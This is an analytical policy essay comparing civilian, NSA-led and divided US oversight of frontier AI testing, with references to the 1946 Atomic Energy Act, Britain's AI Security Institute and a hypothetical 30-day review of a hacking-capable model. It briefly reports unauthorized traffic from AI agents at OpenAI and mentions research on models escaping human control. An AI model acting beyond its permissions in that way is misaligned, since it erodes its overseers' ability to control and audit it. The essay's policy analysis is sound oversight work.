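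Her distinction between a blueprint and a looser lesson helps in reading the 1946 Act. The commission's ownership of material and custody of bombs depended on physical facts about uranium and plutonium, so those powers transfer badly to software. The Military Liaison Committee did not depend on those facts. Congress created it because a civilian agency was doing work that the armed forces cared about, and a civilian agency that tested AI models would also be doing such work.

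## The case for civilian, security-agency and divided oversight

Nearly everyone in the American debate accepts that both civilian and security agencies should have a role in AI oversight. The NSA knows more about hacking than any civilian office, and CAISI already has testing agreements with the leading developers. People disagree about which kind of agency should lead, and especially about who should decide whether a model needs special handling.

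Commerce Department officials argued for a civilian lead in the spring of 2026. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal also want a civilian lead, though their bill would give the work to the Energy Department. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross instead proposed an evaluation center in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and by late summer some officials preferred the NSA. President Biden divided the work in 2024, and Senator Ted Budd wants CAISI and the NSA to work side by side.

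Supporters of giving security agencies the lead have mostly made their case inside the government, so outsiders have to infer it from what anonymous officials say and from the design of Trump's June order. Their opponents have published much more, which makes the civilian case easier to describe but not necessarily stronger.

### The case for a civilian lead

A civilian tester can usually publish more of its work. Jake Taylor, who established CAISI at NIST and now runs a technology company, argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) that AI capabilities are growing faster than the capacity to check them, so outsiders need public tests they can interpret.

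Security officials can reply that public test questions help developers train for the test and show attackers which skills matter. This is a good reason to hide the questions, but a weaker one for hiding the method, the score and the decision. CAISI kept some benchmarks private in its DeepSeek evaluation and still published the results. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar rule for AI companies' records of important decisions: "Classification applies to the content, never to the existence of the record." If a government tester followed this rule, the public would learn that officials had tested a model, who had made the decision and whether anyone had objected, but would not see the attacks.

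However, a civilian office will not necessarily publish its findings. CAISI stopped publishing its evaluations in June, and Congress began asking why in August, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). A legal duty to publish would probably matter more than which department runs the office, although Congress could more easily write such a duty for an office whose work is mostly unclassified.

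Companies may also trust a civilian tester more. Anthropic's cooperation with the NSA over Mythos weakens Commerce's prediction that developers would refuse to deal with intelligence agencies. It is more plausible that a company would give an agency its model but say less about the problems it had already found, which often help testers decide where to look. It would be hard to measure how much the company was leaving out.

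The choice of overseer also matters to foreign governments. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published in July 2026, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy warn that allies would be reluctant to let an industry-funded American body set international standards. Nguyen used to be the NSA's chief AI officer, and Tabassi was NIST's chief AI adviser. Allies would probably be at least as wary of a body run by an American spy agency. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) report in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that ten other countries have set up organizations like Britain's AI Security Institute, and that several of them use the British institute's testing software. CAISI fits into this group more naturally than the NSA does.

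The NSA has its own foreign partners, including GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, and close allies may trust it most on secret matters. But those relationships cover only a small share of the countries where American companies sell AI, and they would do little to persuade a hospital regulator in Seoul that a model is safe.

Many harms from AI have nothing to do with war or espionage. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy think the public would distrust a body that measured only what companies and security agencies fear, while nobody examined jobs, privacy or inequality. The classified benchmark under Trump's order is that narrow, since it measures only hacking. CAISI's mandate has also narrowed and since 2025 has not covered privacy or discrimination, so CAISI and the NSA now differ less on this point than one might expect. Narrow testing also has an advantage, because if the same office had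 to judge AI's effects on jobs and fairness, its opponents in those disputes might stop believing its findings about weapons.

The last argument is that a lead role would concentrate power in the NSA. The agency can already intercept communications and break into foreign networks, and it would also get early access to every major American model. That access might add little, because Trump has already told the security agencies to obtain the best models for their own work. The greater danger is that one agency would use a model first and also decide who else could have it and when. CAISI does no spying, so it would not combine those roles.

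### The case for a security lead

To judge how dangerous a model is, a tester must first know what attackers can do without it. If a model breaks into a hospital's network with a method that criminals have used for years, it makes the attack faster, but defenders know what to expect. Reinventing a technique that only two or three governments possess would be far more serious. The NSA can often tell these cases apart, while CAISI often cannot.

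The NSA could pass on this knowledge without revealing its sources by telling a few CAISI employees with clearances whether a technique was common or rare, which might be all they needed to know. Biden's 2024 memorandum relied on this kind of sharing. But the NSA could answer late or vaguely, and CAISI would have no way to compel a prompt, clear answer.

The NSA also has many more people who know how to attack and defend computers. Their expertise helps the agency judge how serious a test result is. It helps less with running the test, because a model's score depends heavily on the software and instructions around it, and most people with long experience in setting those up work for AI companies. Hacking skill also doesn't qualify the NSA to test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon.

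The security agencies have a stronger case on secure buildings and networks. As Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy point out, any body with early access to the models of every leading company would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. Even without the models, spies would value any list it held of working attacks on common software. A civilian tester could reduce the risk by testing models on the developers' own servers instead of holding copies. The Energy Department, a civilian agency, also has classified laboratories. Secure facilities do not always stop insiders from taking documents, as Edward Snowden did at the NSA.

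Officials close to the president listen to security agencies more readily than to a small office in the Commerce Department. In October the White House was planning to bring in three senior CAISI officials, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report in The Information. They would answer to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios to help manage CAISI about six months earlier. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with Commerce. Supporters of a security-agency lead can argue that even the administration had concluded that Commerce was the wrong place for the work.

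CAISI's small budget supports the same conclusion, but Congress set that budget and can change it. If officials moved the testing because CAISI was too small and had too little influence, they would be treating the results of their own past decisions as a permanent weakness of civilian agencies.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain gave this work to a civilian body, the AI Security Institute, and brought people from the security agencies into it. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It reports a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, which makes it several times CAISI's size. It also has priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of computing resources. DSIT said in its 2025–26 annual report that the institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models.

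Adam Beaumont, formerly GCHQ's chief AI officer, became interim director of the AI Security Institute in September 2025, Transformer reported. Other leaders came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ. By the end of November 2026 the institute had two other directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

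This arrangement answers much of the case for having a security agency lead oversight, because Britain got the benefit of GCHQ's experience without putting it in charge. Britain also did not disqualify people for having worked at an AI company, whereas the White House reportedly forced out Collin Burns partly because he had worked for Anthropic. Besides weapons, the British institute studies how AI might influence people's opinions, whether models might escape human control, and how society could cope as AI spreads through important services.

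The institute is close to the head of government but is not part of his office. In September Jade Leung, who was already advising the prime minister on AI, became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). This gives the testers a route to decision-makers, but could also make them reluctant to embarrass those people. The institute still said publicly that current safety methods had "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

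That willingness is notable because the institute's parent department also promotes the industry. In November 2025 the department set up a Sovereign AI Unit backed by up to £500 million, and it has been designating areas for AI development. So placing a tester in a department that wants economic growth does not necessarily stop the tester from reporting problems. The pressure to stay quiet is probably weaker than in Washington, however, because most of the leading developers are American and a harsh finding hurts Britain less.

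Like CAISI, the institute has no power to make companies share their models. In September 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold new models from the British testers until American agencies had finished their reviews. Access returned after 17 days, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute can no longer take it for granted. The institute's good budget and expert staff could not replace a legal right to see the models. A better-funded CAISI would have the same weakness, because the White House could also ask companies to withhold models from one of its own agencies.

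### The case for dividing the work

Under a divided scheme, NIST would write public methods, CAISI would run the unclassified tests, the Energy Department would test models for nuclear knowledge, and the NSA would handle questions that depend on secrets. Each agency would do the work it is best at, and no single director would control the whole process.

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy would divide oversight by function instead of by clearance. One body would define what "safe" and "tested" mean, another would build shared testing tools, and others would carry out the evaluations, each funded separately. They worry that a testing body that leans too far toward secrecy could become a branch of the intelligence services without their usual legal protections. A body that avoids security work, however, could miss a capability that the United States would then discover through an adversary's attack.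 Their agreement on this approach is significant because they include former AI chiefs of the NSA and NIST.

Trump's June order also names several agencies, but it gives the most important decision to the NSA's director. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu reads the order as letting the director both set the standard and decide which models meet it. Liu objects that nobody outside the process can catch a mistake.

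Liu suggests two changes that would leave the final decision with cleared officials. One would let federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the evaluations. These centers already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for money. They would be good at finding technical errors, but several depend on the Defense Department for contracts and would be less useful if an error suited the department. The other change would have NIST publish criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" who get a model early. This seems easy to justify, since a bank or water company ought to know how to qualify.

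Dividing the work takes time, and Liu concedes that adding an assessor does too. Agencies may also quarrel over which of them is responsible for what, and the answer can change during a test. For example, a model in an unclassified hacking exercise might find a real flaw in software that the armed forces use. The result might then be classified, and the CAISI employee who obtained it might no longer be allowed to discuss it with colleagues.

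Evidence can also get lost between agencies. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe how OpenAI engineers noticed some unauthorized traffic from AI agents in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. That happened inside one company, and two agencies with different computer networks and secrecy rules could easily miss something similar, each assuming the other was following it up.

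These drawbacks are manageable if one agency makes the decision and the others have deadlines, but they become serious when each agency can block the rest, as the NSA could block NIST under their 1989 agreement.

### Could industry or the White House capture a civilian agency?

CAISI needs models and recruits from the companies it tests, so it has reason to stay on good terms with them. The wider market for AI testing has the same weakness. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) points out that safety claims rest on tests that companies run themselves or on outside testers they choose, and it proposes an independent clearinghouse to accredit evaluators and handle their funding.

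Industry money would make this worse. In July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which brokerage firms fund and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises. Companies would submit models up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily and later as a condition of selling them in the United States. Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering a similar plan. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare the funding to that of credit-rating agencies, whose payments from the companies they rated damaged public trust during the 2008 financial crisis. They would accept industry money for shared testing equipment, but not for deciding what counts as safe. That distinction is sensible, though whoever pays for the equipment can still influence what is easy to measure.

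Rasser responds that capture already happened in June, when the government let an unchecked claim from Amazon determine a public decision. He wants Congress to create a security review agency with safeguards against industry influence, and to let it impose emergency measures that are less drastic than a shutdown. This is a persuasive answer to people who want no agency at all. But giving an agency legal power also makes capture more harmful, because a captured agency could then keep a competitor's product off the market instead of only giving bad advice.

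Capture by the White House is the more immediate risk for CAISI. If the October plan went ahead, three senior CAISI officials would answer partly to Cairncross, who advocates having intelligence agencies lead oversight, even though CAISI would formally remain part of a civilian department.

A security agency would offer no protection from this, because the NSA's director answers to the president through the Secretary of War. Since the Supreme Court's ruling in June, an independent commission would not offer much protection either. But outsiders would find it harder to notice interference at a security agency. If a political appointee softened a public finding, researchers could rerun the test and complain. If the finding were classified, only officials whose careers depended on the same administration could object, unless Congress gave some of its own members access.

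### Would a security agency keep a capability for its own use?

A spy agency that keeps a software flaw secret for its own use leaves everyone else exposed. In 2017 hackers published attack tools they had stolen from the NSA, and other attackers used one to spread the WannaCry worm, which disrupted British hospitals.

The NSA could be tempted to keep quiet about flaws that an AI model found during testing, though it could not keep the model itself secret, because the developer built it and knows roughly what it can do. The agency might also prefer that trusted partners get the model later, since they would use it to repair flaws that the agency was exploiting. Calling a model "covered" can give the government up to 30 days of early access, so an agency that wanted to try every new model would have a reason to set the threshold for that label low.

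None of this shows that the NSA would behave badly. It also has defensive duties, and American banks and military networks run on the same software as everyone else. A low threshold might also be the cautious choice, but outsiders could not tell caution from self-interest. NIST had the same difficulty with the NSA's advice.

Moving the tests to CAISI would reduce the conflict without ending it, because CAISI would have to ask the NSA about the most serious flaws, and so the NSA would learn of them. A firm rule on disclosure would help under any arrangement. For example, it could require the tester to report every new flaw to the software's maker within a week, unless a senior civilian outside the security agencies approved an exception in writing. Cleared members of Congress could review the exceptions. The NSA might lose some opportunities to spy, which would be a real loss, but the developer's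 staff, or a foreign company with a similar model, might soon find the same flaws.

### A worked example: one model, 30 days

The following example uses an imaginary developer. The NSA-led version is close to Trump's order, while the other two are possible alternatives.

A company has built a model that can apparently find and exploit unknown flaws in a common operating system. It reports this to the government and gives officials access to the model on day 1. It plans to give the model to banks and hospital networks on day 31, and to the public later. The model scores slightly above the official threshold on a hacking benchmark.

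Several benchmark exercises have solutions online, and without them the model would fall just below the threshold. CAISI's testers are likely to notice this. But only the NSA knows that a foreign hacking group has developed software that would make the model considerably more dangerous. On balance, the model deserves special handling.

#### Civilian lead

CAISI gets access on day 1 under its existing agreement with the developer and tells CISA and the NSA that it has started. Its cyber team tests the model until day 10. On day 11 CAISI shows the preliminary score to the developer, whose engineers help confirm that some of the answers were online. CAISI also asks the NSA whether foreign hackers have anything that would change its assessment. The NSA is still considering how much it can say.

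On day 20, CAISI's director decides that the model is not covered. The developer can now release it to everyone at once, so it drops its plan for early access. The NSA objects on day 22 but has no formal appeal, so its director calls the White House, and the outcome depends on who takes the call. The hospitals may lose their head start because the right information arrived two days late.

#### NSA lead

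The NSA tests the model in a classified facility from day 1 to day 8. Its analysts recognize the danger from the foreign group immediately. The NSA's director consults the National Cyber Director, the science adviser and CISA's director, then decides on day 12 that the model is covered. The decision is correct and comes eight days sooner than CAISI's.

The developer learns the result but not the reasons, and suspects that the benchmark overstated the model's skill. The order provides no appeal. The company could leave the voluntary program, but it remembers what export controls did to Anthropic in June. NIST might not be told about the problem. By day 30 the partners are ready to receive the model, but the faulty exercises remain in the benchmark and will distort the next company's score. The operating system's maker may also still not have been told about the flaw.

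#### Divided scheme

Both agencies receive access on day 1 and must exchange results by day 10. CAISI explains the problem with the online answers. The NSA tells a few cleared CAISI employees about the foreign group's software. The agencies spend the next week arguing over the reasonable question of whether a threshold for models should account for tools that someone else has.

CAISI must make the final decision by day 18. If it decides that the model is not covered, the NSA has three days to persuade the Secretary of War to appeal, and the president has until day 25 to rule. The developer can appeal to the Commerce Secretary on the same schedule.

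Under the 1989 agreement between NIST and the NSA, a working group alone would have had 60 days, twice the whole 30-day window. The 1946 Act would allow too little delay in a case like this, because it did not require the Atomic Energy Commission to pause during an appeal. A commission could usually reverse a decision about a laboratory or a shipment of uranium, but nobody can recall a model's weights after publication. The divided scheme should therefore treat the model as covered while an appeal is pending, but only until day 30, so that neither agency can delay it indefinitely.

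#### The three schemes by function

The last column shows which institution from the 1946 Act could help with the weakness in each row.

| Function | Civilian lead | NSA lead | Divided scheme | 1946 device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | CAISI corrects the score but misses a classified fact | The NSA has the classified fact but misses an error in the test | Both test and exchange results by day 10 | Outside scientific advisers, some with clearances |
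| Setting the threshold | CAISI, with public methods | The NSA's director, in secret | CAISI, after consulting the NSA | Outside scientific advisers |
| Deciding whether the model is covered | CAISI on day 20: no | The NSA's director on day 12: yes | CAISI by day 18, or the president by day 25 | Liaison committee with a right to information |
| Hearing appeals | The Commerce Secretary for the developer; nobody formally for the NSA | Nobody | The president for the NSA; the Commerce Secretary for the developer | Liaison committee with an appeal to the president |
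| Telling others | CISA and the NSA on day 1; a public summary later | Officials whom the order names; the developer learns the result | Both agencies and CISA on day 1; a public summary without the secrets | Dedicated congressional committee with access to secrets |
| Deciding on release | The developer | The developer | The developer | None |

The liaison committee represented the armed forces in 1946, but under an NSA lead it would have to represent civilian agencies. CAISI and perhaps the Energy Department would need the right to see the NSA's work and take disagreements to the president. Scientific advisers with security clearances could have caught the faulty exercises in the same way, as long as the NSA did not choose all the advisers.

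A congressional committee would be too slow to settle a dispute in 30 days. It would be useful afterwards, when it could compare the NSA's decisions over a year and ask why some flaws had gone unreported. Its members would need to be willing to annoy both the agencies and the industry, and the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy was often unwilling to do so over reactors.

The 1946 institutions do not help with the last row, on release. Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish the ability to check a system from the authority to stop it, and all three schemes deal only with checking. If the testers concluded on day 29 that nobody should release the model, they could warn the developer and the president, but whichever agency had the lead, the government would have to fall back on export controls or ask Congress for a new power.
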